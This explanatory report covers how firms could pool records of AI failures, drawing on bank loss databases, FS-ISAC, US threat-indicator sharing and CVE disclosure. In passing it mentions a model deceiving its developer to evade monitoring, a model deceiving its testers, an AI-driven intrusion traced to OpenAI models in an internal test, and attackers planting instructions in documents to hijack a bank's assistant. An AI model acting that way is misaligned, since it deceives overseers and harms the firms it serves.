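# Sharing AI Incidents Among Large Firms: Shared Databases of Failures and Competition Law

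## What AI incident sharing is and why a single firm sees too little

AI incident sharing is the voluntary, ongoing exchange of information about AI failures among firms, and sometimes between firms and governments. The firms may build AI models, as OpenAI and Google do, or depend on models that others built, as banks mostly do. The most organised form of sharing uses a confidential database. Members send in records of what went wrong, a common body (an incident utility) compares them, and members get back warnings and statistics that none could have produced alone. Banks share records of operational losses this way, and companies in many industries do the same for cyberattacks. Such sharing is less common for AI failures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance, and says that organisations now learn lessons in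 isolation and share them inconsistently, if at all.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a bank's AI assistant quotes a customer the wrong interest rate. This is an incident if the customer signs the loan and a near miss if a clerk spots the error first, but the fault in the system is the same.

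Official definitions of an AI incident agree on actual harm but differ on near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so a bank's costly error counts even if nobody is injured. Near misses are classed separately as AI hazards, along with risks and conditions that could plausibly lead to an incident. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, include near misses in their definition of an incident, which is "an alleged harm or near harm event"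 (quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that legislators have split the same way. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to a "serious incident", which requires realised harm. California's SB 53 mostly requires harm too, but it also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that nobody has yet built a widely adopted equivalent for AI. Firms that pool only incidents learn of a fault only after it has harmed someone.

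A systemic incident hits many firms, at once or in turn, because they share a model, supplier, method or weakness. It can be trivial at every firm and still large in total. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one model's failure across many separate deployments is one incident or many. Anyone running a shared database has to settle this early, because forty reports of one fault call for a different response than forty separate faults.

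### How one failure reaches many firms

The simplest way for firms to share a flaw is through a common supplier. If forty banks screen loan applications with the same model, any flaw in it affects all forty. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result: a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the mistakes coincide. Later work added the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that different models may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data.

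A firm that buys from a different vendor from its rivals may still share their weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

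Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model drawn at random, the figure stayed around 20%. Part of that gap must come from models correctly ranking the same weak applicants low, so it overstates the shared error. It still suggests that a mix of vendors may offer little protection.

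Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in how models construct text predict independent errors. Across 38 models, pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of tests. The association is modest (a mean partial correlation of −0.216). Still, some pairs are more independent than others, and Tieman and Markou argue that counting providers does little to identify them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors across providers in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with overlapping training data as one likely cause. All of these studies used test questions or simulations. None measured failures in live business systems, and firms keep data on those failures to themselves.

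A failure can also spread between firms when one firm's output is another firm's input. Say a vendor's AI summarises company accounts, a bank's model uses the summaries to set credit limits, and an insurer's model relies on those limits. An error in the summary passes to the bank and then to the insurer, and each receives an input that looks ordinary. Perset and Aranda's definition expressly includes incidents that arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems, including AI agents.

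A single firm often can't tell from its own logs why an AI output was wrong. The cause may lie in the model, in the firm's data, or in the way its engineers connected the two, and the quickest way to find out would be to ask another user of the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that responsible developers and deployers hold detailed logs of their own systems' failures but nothing about anyone else's. Public databases cover more firms, but they draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, and mostly hold high-level descriptions that are good enough for spotting trends but too thin for finding causes. Sometimes two companies each hold part of the evidence about one event. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the company had reconstructed an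 AI-driven intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events. OpenAI did not say until the following week, ITPro reported, that its own models had been responsible, during an internal test.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one fault disables many units that everyone had treated as separate. The best-documented recent case comes from ordinary software. The security company CrowdStrike described it in CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and then in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024):

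1. On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released a new version of its Falcon sensor, the program that watches customers' computers for attacks. A template in it defined 21 input fields. The code that fed the template supplied 20.
2. Between 5 March and 24 April the company sent out four sets of detection rules based on the template. All of them accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing input, and the rules worked.
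3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it sent out two more sets, with no staged rollout. One required a specific match in the 21st field. Sensors tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.
4. At 05:27, 78 minutes later, CrowdStrike withdrew the update. By then, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

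That small share included machines at airlines, payment systems, hospitals and emergency phone services, according to an article published by USENIX, the computing association. The damage also spread between firms. *CrowdStrike outage*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found that some affected financial firms supplied services that other financial firms depended on.

The faulty file was configuration data, separate from the AI models that the sensor also carries. But its delivery resembles that of hosted AI models, since a company that hosts a model can also change what all its customers are running in a single step.

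A shared record of failures could not have warned anyone of this particular bug. No customer had seen the 21st field cause trouble before, so none had anything to contribute, and 78 minutes is too short for firms to write, compare and circulate reports. But related failures had occurred earlier. Neowin reported that in April 2024 a CrowdStrike update crashed every server running Debian Linux at a civic technology lab. CrowdStrike took weeks to explain that its tests had not included that configuration. Users of another system, Rocky Linux, had crashes after an upgrade. TechSpot wrote that the April disruption was hardly noticed.

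These were different bugs, and it would be hindsight to claim that they predicted the July outage. But pooled incident reports might have shown a pattern of the supplier sending updates to customers' machines without adequate testing. Customers who saw that pattern could have demanded the power to delay updates, though they might not have. CrowdStrike gave them that power after the outage.

The FCA found that firms with established ways of exchanging information with their suppliers responded faster to the crash. Microsoft and its cloud rivals Google and Amazon also shared information about the damage with each other.

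### Sharing, reporting and response

That exchange between Microsoft and its rivals was incident response, which people often confuse with incident sharing and incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three roughly as follows.

| | Incident sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
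|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, with no event needed to start it | After a qualifying event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the event |
| Direction | Among all the participants | From the firm to an authority | Varies with the event |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |

The law usually compels firms to report incidents, while sharing depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that near misses and other minor events mostly belong in voluntary channels, and warns that firms will hold back if taking part in a sharing scheme can itself trigger a duty to report. The Forum is an industry body whose members already have a sharing agreement and would bear the burden of any wider mandate, so one should expect it to favour the voluntary route. Dixon and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology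 at Georgetown University, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, instead argue for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. A mandate reaches firms that would rather stay silent, which no voluntary scheme can do. The Forum's warning would still apply under a broad mandate, because firms would speak more freely in a channel that does not double as a filing with the regulator.

### Why firms hold back

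The case for pooling incident records is old by the standards of the field, but firms seldom do it on their own. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, observed that a firm that discloses an incident bears the harm, mainly bad publicity, while everyone who reads the disclosure benefits. By default, then, developers publish their successes. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, called this "a classic collective action problem" and added that a firm has even less reason to disclose when it can't trust its competitors to do the same. Every firm might prefer that all of them share, but each still does best individually by reading the others' records and contributing none.

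Both papers proposed anonymity as a remedy. A trusted third party would collect incident reports in confidence, remove the names and circulate the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymisation a solvable engineering problem and AI incidents less sensitive than cybersecurity ones. That seems right for a pool of several hundred deployers but doubtful for half a dozen leading developers, because a description precise enough to be useful will often identify the model, and therefore the company. Anonymity also only makes contributing less risky. A firm that contributes nothing still benefits from reading other firms' reports, unless the pool's rules prevent it.

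Competition law matters for incident sharing because the firms that could learn most from one another are often rivals. Competition authorities worry when rivals exchange competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs, customers, capacity or release plans, because firms that know these things about each other can align their conduct without an explicit agreement. An incident record can easily contain such information. For example, a note that a fix will ship with the next model in March reveals a release plan along with a safety detail.

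### The choices in building a scheme

Anyone setting up a scheme must first decide what to record, including whether near misses count. Each record needs enough technical detail for a second firm to recognise the same fault in its own systems, but more detail makes the contributor easier to identify.

Someone also has to hold the records. Brundage and colleagues wanted a neutral party under non-disclosure agreements, with researchers on staff to look for patterns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes insurers, but concedes that they have tended to keep data to themselves when it might give them an edge in pricing. A public authority would have standing and permanence, but firms may treat anything they tell it as a report.

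Deciding who may see the records is difficult, mainly because of the supplier that built the faulty model. It is best able to repair the model, but the records also embarrass it. Members have to choose whether the supplier can read everything, read only what concerns its own products, or receive a summary after the others have protected themselves.

The need to stay lawful affects every other part of the project. Before adding the first record, the founders must determine which facts the database must never contain, who will check each entry before rivals can read it, and which countries' competition laws apply to the exchange.

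## How banks pool records of losses and attacks

Banks faced most of these choices more than twenty years ago, and two of the schemes they built are still running. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), founded in 1999, circulates warnings about attacks, sometimes within hours. The Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX), founded in 2002, works in quarterly cycles and collects records of money that banks have lost through their own failures and through outside events. Both are non-profits run for their members.

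### Why banks wanted each other's losses

Banking regulators define operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes mistyped trades, fraud, data centre crashes and lawsuits over badly sold products. Most of these losses are small, but a few are big enough to threaten the bank, and a single bank has seen too few of those to estimate how often they happen.

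Basel II, the international capital rules of 2004, made that gap urgent. Under its "advanced measurement approach", a bank could use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, but the model had to cover losses so large that they should occur in only one year in a thousand. No bank has records that long. Several international banks therefore set up ORX to supply their models with outside events, according to *ORX seeks to double membership*, an early report by the trade publication Risk.net.

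Suppose a typical bank suffers a certain kind of disaster once in 50 years. It will probably see none in a decade, but 79 such banks together would see one or two every year. The comparison holds only if the banks are broadly alike, and much of the statistical trouble with pooled data comes from their differences.

A pool also needs enough members. When ORX had 15 banks, its chairman, Joe Sabatini of JP Morgan, thought the pool needed 20 to 30. After five years it had 36 institutions and 63,554 recorded events, as Risk.net reported in *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events, with gross losses of €674 billion.

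The Basel Committee dropped the advanced measurement approach from its standards in 2017, but banks still pool their loss data. They use it to compare themselves with their peers and to test their assumptions about what could go wrong. A capital rule led banks to start the pool, and they have found it useful enough to keep without the rule. AI firms have no equivalent rule that would prompt them to start one.

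### A quarter at ORX

ORX membership is open to banks, insurers and asset managers that can submit loss data in its format. In 2026 ORX charges £47,250 a year, plus a joining fee of £59,500. *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011), a rulebook that ORX revised in 2012, gives the most detailed public account of the process. Its procedure for banks is roughly as follows.

1. The bank selects every operational loss of €20,000 or more, counted before any recoveries. If one root cause produced many losses, the bank enters them as a single event.
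2. It classifies each event by business line, event type, product, process and country. For losses of €10 million or more it adds up to three alleged causes, the legal jurisdiction, the type of claimant and the role the bank was playing.
3. It sends its entire loss history, with any corrections to old records, and its gross income for the quarter.
4. ORX runs a set of tests on the data. If a record looks wrong, the accounting firm PwC takes the query to the bank and brings back the answer. A working group then decides whether the data are good enough to release.
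5. Members receive the pooled data. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* now offers them benchmarks and line-by-line records of events, which they can download for their own analysis.

The grouping rule in step 1 partly settles whether many reports of one fault count as one incident. If a wrong price in a reference table causes errors in a thousand trades at one bank, ORX wants one record. The rule applies only within a single bank, so the same fault at forty banks would still produce forty records. ORX's latest standards, from September 2025, add a category for "industry loss events", which seems the natural place to link those records.

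Removing names is only a small part of how ORX protects its contributors. A bank reports the country of each loss, but other members see only the region, because a large loss in a country with two big banks would be easy to trace. ORX adds new members' past records in batches of at least four banks, so that nobody can work out one newcomer's losses by comparing the database before and after. A bank that leaves can't withdraw its data, because the gap would show which records were its own and would break the time series for everyone else. ORX can also question a record through PwC, without contacting the bank that submitted it.

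A bank must contribute its own records to take part in the global exchange, so it can't free-ride on everyone else's. Any firm in the sector that doesn't want to contribute can buy a cheaper option, ORX Lite, which ORX's *From insight to impact* (2026) lists at £10,250 a year. It includes the summaries in the annual loss reports, but only contributors get the detailed records in the data exchange.

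### How pooled losses mislead

The reporting threshold distorts the data most predictably. If a bank has 100 losses in a year, 90 of €5,000 and 10 of €100,000, its average loss is €14,500. The pool receives only the ten large losses, so it shows an average of €100,000, almost seven times too high, and a tenth of the true number of losses. The total is much less distorted, because the pool still captures €1 million of the €1.45 million lost.

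Statisticians can correct for a known threshold T if they can estimate F(T), the share of all losses that fall below it. In the pool, the probability of each larger loss is its true probability divided by 1 − F(T), and the true number of losses is the reported number divided by 1 − F(T). In the example, 1 − F(T) is 0.1, so ten reported losses imply a hundred real ones. Nobody in the pool can observe F(T), so the analyst has to use the large losses to assume how the small ones are distributed, and a wrong assumption will affect every estimate.

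The problem gets worse when banks miss some losses above the threshold. A bank with poor internal reporting may notice only losses above €50,000, even if the rules set a lower threshold, and its losses will then look rarer and more severe than other banks'. Baud, Frachot and Roncalli (2002), in *Internal Data, External Data and Consortium Data for Operational Risk Measurement*, showed that a bank will overestimate its risk if it mixes such data with its own without allowing for these hidden thresholds. They proposed estimating the thresholds from the data, along with the losses. ORX tries to reduce the problem in the data itself, through quality checks and an annual data review.

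Banks also differ in size, so ORX collects gross income to let members compare losses per €100 of income. A bank that earns €50 billion and loses €250 million has lost 50 cents per €100, while one that earns €2 billion and loses €20 million has lost €1. This ratio is a fair way to compare yearly totals, but it works poorly for rescaling a single loss. Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa (2000), in *Is the Size of an Operational Loss Related to Firm Size?*, found that firm size explained only about 5% of the variation in the size of individual losses. If an event cost one bank €100 million, a bank a tenth of its size can't assume that a similar event would cost it €10 million.

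ORX reported that total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but part of that fall may disappear as cases close. Lawsuits can take years to settle, ORX's rules give banks some choice in how they report money set aside for litigation, and members can revise old records. ORX also found that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. That increase is relevant to AI, but a handful of very expensive outages could have caused it.

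Labels are another source of error, because two banks can label the same event differently, and this will happen more often as the categories get finer. When the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, consulted on a new set of categories, ORX warned that detailed data could give "a false sense of accuracy" if firms applied the labels inconsistently. The pooled data may also not represent banks in general, since banks that can pay the fee and meet the data standards are probably better at recording losses than banks that can't, and may be better at avoiding them.

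### How FS-ISAC turns one bank's attack into a warning

FS-ISAC is much larger than ORX, with more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). ORX charges a flat fee, whereas FS-ISAC sorts firms into seven tiers by industry and by assets, revenue or assets under management. Firms in the lowest tier get four logins to the alert system, and those in the highest get an unlimited number. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical warnings.

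FS-ISAC, a warning service paid for by its users, took in $50.9 million in 2024 and spent $45.9 million, according to Civic Intelligence, which compiles tax filings. Valerie Abend, then chief executive of FS-ISAC, said in its *Where Trust Meets Action* that it takes no money from public authorities.

Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, a bank that finds malicious software sending data from its network to an unfamiliar server may submit what it knows, but is not required to. Software confirms that the submission comes from a member, extracts technical traces such as the server's address or a fingerprint of the malicious file, and checks them against other sources. An analyst assesses the result. FS-ISAC then issues an alert, which names the bank only if the bank has agreed, and marks it under the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how far readers may share it. Members can also receive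 the technical traces as an automated feed, so their systems can start looking for the same server without anyone having to read a report.

This anonymity is weaker than ORX's, because FS-ISAC knows who sent the alert and hides the name only from other members. But it lets FS-ISAC's analysts check facts with the victim while an attack is still going on. ORX doesn't need to do this, since its members exchange coded records quarterly.

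For a major event, FS-ISAC opens chat channels for all members and can open private ones for the firms directly hit. FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* also describes short-notice calls with people who have direct knowledge of the attack, and follow-up reports on the lessons. In 2025, after several incidents at the sector's key suppliers, FS-ISAC added "rapid response calls" within hours of an incident's announcement. Between events, members can rehearse by talking through an invented attack, practising technical responses in a simulated network or joining sector-wide exercises.

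FS-ISAC limits suppliers' and regulators' access to its members' channels. Security vendors can take part in some of its work but can't use the alert system or the members' chat. Large suppliers such as Google Cloud can explain a problem to all members through a separate programme. Regulators' staff can use the members' channels only if they are authorised and need the information for purposes such as protecting their own institution's systems. Central banks and regulators also have another forum, which FS-ISAC runs for them. FS-ISAC passes members' information to governments only with the permission of whoever supplied it.

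The rules also forbid members from discussing competitively sensitive information, such as pricing or plans, whether their own or a supplier's. Nobody may use FS-ISAC to recommend a coordinated boycott of a product. Each firm has to decide on its own whether an alert should change what it buys. A member could presumably warn the others that a supplier's software has a security flaw, but not propose that they all cancel their contracts.

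Evidence of how much this sharing helps members is thin. FS-ISAC says one member used two of its reports to identify a fraudulent North Korean IT worker who had applied for 12 jobs at the firm. It says another learned of a supplier's data breach from FS-ISAC and acted before news sites reported it. These accounts are plausible, but FS-ISAC chose them. Its other figures measure participation, with roughly 5,000 people attending events in person and 68,000 online. Prevented attacks leave no losses to count, so testing whether warnings work would require comparing firms that received one with similar firms that didn't. ORX's detailed loss data likewise don't show whether membership reduces losses.

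Voluntary contribution may also not be enough. FS-ISAC has 5,000 members and has built trust over a quarter-century, yet when Abend presented a new strategy in March 2026, her first request to members was still to share threat intelligence on its platforms in real time.

### What regulators add

Article 45 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, expressly allows financial firms to share information about cyber threats, including technical traces, attackers' methods and security alerts. The sharing must aim to strengthen resilience and take place within trusted communities of financial firms. The arrangement must also protect sensitive information and have rules of conduct that respect business confidentiality, data protection law and guidelines on competition policy. Its members must set the conditions for taking part and, where appropriate, define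 the role of public authorities and technology suppliers. Each firm must tell its supervisor when it joins or leaves.

Article 45 allows banks to share information about cyber threats under certain conditions. It doesn't require them to share, and it doesn't exempt them from competition law. A bank that finds attackers hiding instructions in documents to hijack its AI assistant could fairly safely share that under Article 45. Because the article doesn't cover failures in general, it is much less help if the bank's credit model starts to misjudge self-employed applicants and no attacker is involved.

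The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, has worked on how banks report incidents to authorities. A bank that operates in ten countries may have to describe one outage to ten or more authorities, each with its own form. In April 2025 the Board published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of fields for reporting operational incidents, including cyber incidents. The fields cover who is reporting, what happened, how bad it was and, once the incident is over, what caused it and what the firm learned. A firm can update the same report as it finds out more. Authorities can adopt all or part of FIRE, and they still decide which incidents a firm must report.

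FIRE does not create a pool, and an authority that uses it has no duty to send anything back to the firms. It could still save a pool a lot of work. If banks already have to fill in FIRE's fields for supervisors, an incident utility that uses the same fields can ask for a copy of part of the record instead of a second investigation. Reporting to supervisors and sharing with the utility would have to stay legally separate, for the reasons the Frontier Model Forum gave about firms withholding information.

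### Where AI failures go at present

An AI failure can already enter ORX's data, but it would be hard to find there. Suppose a bank's AI assistant quotes the wrong rate to 3,000 customers and the bank refunds each of them €15. The total is €45,000, so under the 2012 rules this is one reportable event. The bank would classify it by what went wrong for the customers, and an analyst who later searched the pool for AI failures might miss it. If the refunds had been €5 each, the event would have fallen below the reporting threshold and would not have entered the pool.

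ORX has recently made its categories better suited to this. Banks had been replacing the old Basel event types with their own, so ORX worked with the consultancy Oliver Wyman on a common taxonomy that separates an event from its causes and consequences. In 2025 ORX announced that banks would start using it for loss data, along with "risk flags" for problems that cut across the categories. A fraud, for example, could also be flagged as involving a supplier. ORX gave climate, cyber, resilience and third parties as examples of areas that needed this treatment. It did not list AI, but it expected the new taxonomy to reveal more about model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty model.

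By March 2026 banks had completed a first round under the new system. The data were still partial, but ORX's *The power of a common language* reported that many third-party risks showed up only when banks used the detailed categories and the flags. The same would probably hold for AI, because without a flag an AI failure looks like an ordinary processing error or a customer complaint.

The EBA also published its own taxonomy in August 2025, with the seven Basel event types and 26 subcategories (ORX, *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy*, 2025). Experts told WatersTechnology that the taxonomy's extra flags could let banks track losses connected with AI (*New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*). AI entered Risk.net's 2026 poll, *Top 10 op risks*, in fifth place, but firms were split over whether to treat it as a separate category or as a cause of other risks.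 Treating it as a cause seems more practical for a shared database, because firms can add an AI flag to a fraud, a data leak or a bad loan without having to choose between AI and the existing category.

FS-ISAC's work on AI has mostly been guidance. It has a working group on AI risk and has issued advisories on AI systems that find software vulnerabilities and on what banks should expect of their suppliers now that these systems exist. Its March 2026 strategy lists emerging technologies, including AI, as one of four priorities. ORX held discussions in 2026 on using AI responsibly and on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. This work helps banks prepare for AI, but it does not provide a register of AI failures.

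### What an AI pool could borrow

Much of ORX's design would work for AI with little change. An incident utility could collect precise records and return less detailed ones, admit newcomers' histories in batches, keep the data of members who leave, and reserve the detailed records for contributors. However, batching hides which firm a record came from only if there are enough firms. It can work for four banks among 79, but four AI developers might make up most of the market, so batching suits a pool of firms that use AI far better than a pool of firms that build it.

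The contribution rule would need to be adjusted for AI incidents. Every large bank has operational losses above €20,000, so a member that reported none would arouse suspicion. But a firm with few AI incidents may have nothing to submit, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a firm that was hiding incidents. Counting near misses as contributions would help, because almost everyone who uses AI has them.

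ORX uses the amount of money lost to decide which events to record, to rank them, to add them up and to compare banks. This measure is the hardest part to replace, because many AI failures have no financial loss to record. An assistant may reveal one customer's medical details to another, or a model may deceive the people testing it, without costing anyone money that quarter. A money threshold would also exclude near misses by definition. An AI pool therefore needs a different test for what to record, perhaps the number of people affected or the failure of a safeguard, although such measures are harder to add up than sums of money.

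Gross income is also a poor measure of exposure. Ten failures in a thousand decisions is a much higher rate than ten in ten million, so members would need to report how often they use each system. Firms may regard this information as commercially sensitive, and among competitors it could well be.

Records of AI incidents may also lose value faster than records of bank losses. A bank can still learn from a case of rogue trading in 2005, but a fault specific to one version of an AI model matters much less once the supplier has retired that version. The general type of failure may still recur in the next version.

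An AI pool could adopt the speed, analysts and separate supplier channel of FS-ISAC, but FS-ISAC's automated matching is harder to copy. A malicious server has the same address whichever bank it attacks, whereas an AI model may fail on one wording of a question and handle another. Members would need an example they can run on their own systems, and a single clean result wouldn't prove that they were safe. The politics also differ, because banks that share news of an attack have a common outside enemy, while the party at fault in an AI failure may be a supplier that all the members depend on, or the member filing the report.

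Loss records described cyber incidents badly, so ORX runs a separate service for them with its own reporting standards. ORX's *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards* include categories for the type of attacker, the method of attack and the controls that failed. The service has more than 30 subscribing firms and more than 30 data fields for each event. Banks that want to pool records of their AI failures could start in the same way, with a separate AI record inside an institution they already trust, instead of building a new one.

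## How companies share cyber threats and software flaws

Companies in many other industries also share security information. They share threat indicators within restricted groups, but routinely publish software flaws once a fix exists. A threat indicator is a trace of an attacker, such as the address of a server that malicious software contacts. A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a product that an attacker could exploit. An AI incident can resemble either a threat or a flaw. Criminals who trick chatbots into revealing customer data are a threat to everyone who runs a chatbot, while a model's tendency to misread dates is a product flaw.

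### From one company's detection to another's firewall

Suppose an electricity company's mail filter catches a fake invoice whose attachment would have installed a program controlled from a server abroad. The company can warn others through an ISAC, its security supplier or Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free exchange that the US government has run since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, operates AIS, and the department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has audited it repeatedly. According to the inspector general's reports *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) and *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an indicator travels roughly as follows.

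1. The company records the server's address and the file's fingerprint in a standard format and sends the record to CISA's system.
2. Software scans the record for personal data. If it flags anything, an analyst removes details that have no direct connection to the threat.
3. CISA removes the company's name. It needs the company's consent before it tells other federal agencies who sent the record.
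4. CISA adds an "opinion score", which shows whether other sources corroborate the indicator. It also keeps a list of addresses known to be harmless, so that AIS doesn't circulate them as threats.
5. Subscribers' systems collect the record from one of three feeds: one for federal agencies, one for all participants and one for companies with a closer agreement with CISA.
6. Each subscriber decides what to block. A cautious one might load only high-scoring indicators into its firewall, which then refuses connections to the server and alerts staff if a machine inside has tried to reach it.

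The format in step 1 is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), and a companion standard, TAXII, governs how computers send and request the records. A STIX indicator must include a pattern to look for and the time from which it is valid. An expiry date, a confidence level and a description are optional. A machine can use a record with only the required fields to block an address, but an analyst can't learn from it what the attacker wanted or whether the address is still dangerous. Attackers rent servers and abandon them, so an address that was dangerous in March may belong to an innocent business by June.

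Automation also leaves out companies that lack the staff for it. DHS OIG found that smaller agencies and firms could describe an attack in an email but struggled to turn the description into a machine-readable record. An ISAC or a commercial service can connect to AIS for them.

Whoever shares a warning also has to say how widely recipients may share it. Most of the field uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It has four colours, one with a stricter variant.

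| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as its industry, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

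The protocol is a convention with no legal force of its own, although an ISAC can write it into its membership rules. It controls only who sees the information, so a pool needs a separate rule forbidding recipients from using a rival's incident in a sales pitch. The sender can relax a label over time. For example, a warning might start as red while an attacker is still inside the network and become green a week later, with the victim's details removed.

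### From a discovered flaw to a public record

Software flaws go through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the product's maker time to fix the flaw before anyone else hears of it. For example, a researcher who discovers that a popular payroll program lets strangers read salary files would first report this only to the program's maker.

1. She reports it privately to the program's maker. If nobody answers, she can turn to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
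2. The maker reproduces the fault and works out which versions have it. If the fault lies in a component that other products also use, the maker or the coordinator warns the other makers in confidence.
3. An organisation with the authority to number flaws reserves an entry in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Many large software companies number the flaws in their own products.
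4. The researcher and the maker agree on a publication date. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, normally gives makers 90 days to produce a fix. Without a deadline, a maker could stay silent indefinitely.
5. The maker releases the fix with a notice, and the CVE entry becomes public. Customers look for the affected version in their systems and update it.

MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the CVE catalogue since 1999 with US government money. Each short entry contains a number, a description, the affected products and some links. Its main use is to give a flaw a shared name. If forty companies cite the same CVE number in their reports, everyone can see that they mean the same flaw. Companies that pool reports of AI incidents can't yet count on this.

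Publishing a notice about a flaw that has been fixed helps defenders more than attackers. Customers need to know about the flaw to install the fix, and a skilled attacker can often find it anyway by comparing the program before and after the update. The notice also describes a product, so it doesn't expose any particular victim. Customers who are slow to update face more danger after publication, but without the notice they would have no reason to update quickly.

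A public warning about an attack in progress may alert the intruders, who can then switch servers, destroy evidence or hide deeper in the network. It may also identify the victim while its lawyers and engineers are still working out what happened, and early accounts are often wrong. Other companies may still need to hear about the attack within hours, so companies share the information in closed groups, with labels that restrict who can see it.

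Sometimes a flaw becomes public when attackers are already exploiting it. In November 2021 a security team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba privately reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. By 10 December a fix and working attack code were both public, and attacks had begun. The first fix was incomplete, and that defect got its own CVE number. Withholding the details until there was a perfect fix would have been pointless by then, because attackers already had them and many defenders didn't.

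The CVE system suits some AI failures better than others. A bug in the software around a model can have an affected version, a fix and a publication date. A model's tendency to give bad answers to certain wordings often has no single faulty line of code, and the supplier may only be able to make it rarer. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, but they still need to be told about a failure because they may have acted on the faulty answers for months.

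### Many readers and few contributors

Even when AIS had many participants, few supplied information. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The auditors called the shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information.

These counts probably exaggerate the free-riding a little. One participant may be an ISAC that represents hundreds of firms, and some organisations have nothing new to report. Officials told the auditors in 2025 that some federal agencies didn't think they were mature enough to produce indicators useful to others. Still, AIS is free and, unlike ORX, doesn't require participants to give anything in return, so a company that only reads loses nothing.

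DHS OIG published CISA's figures for the years that followed.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Most of the collapse in 2022 happened because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes the agency's departure to unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS.

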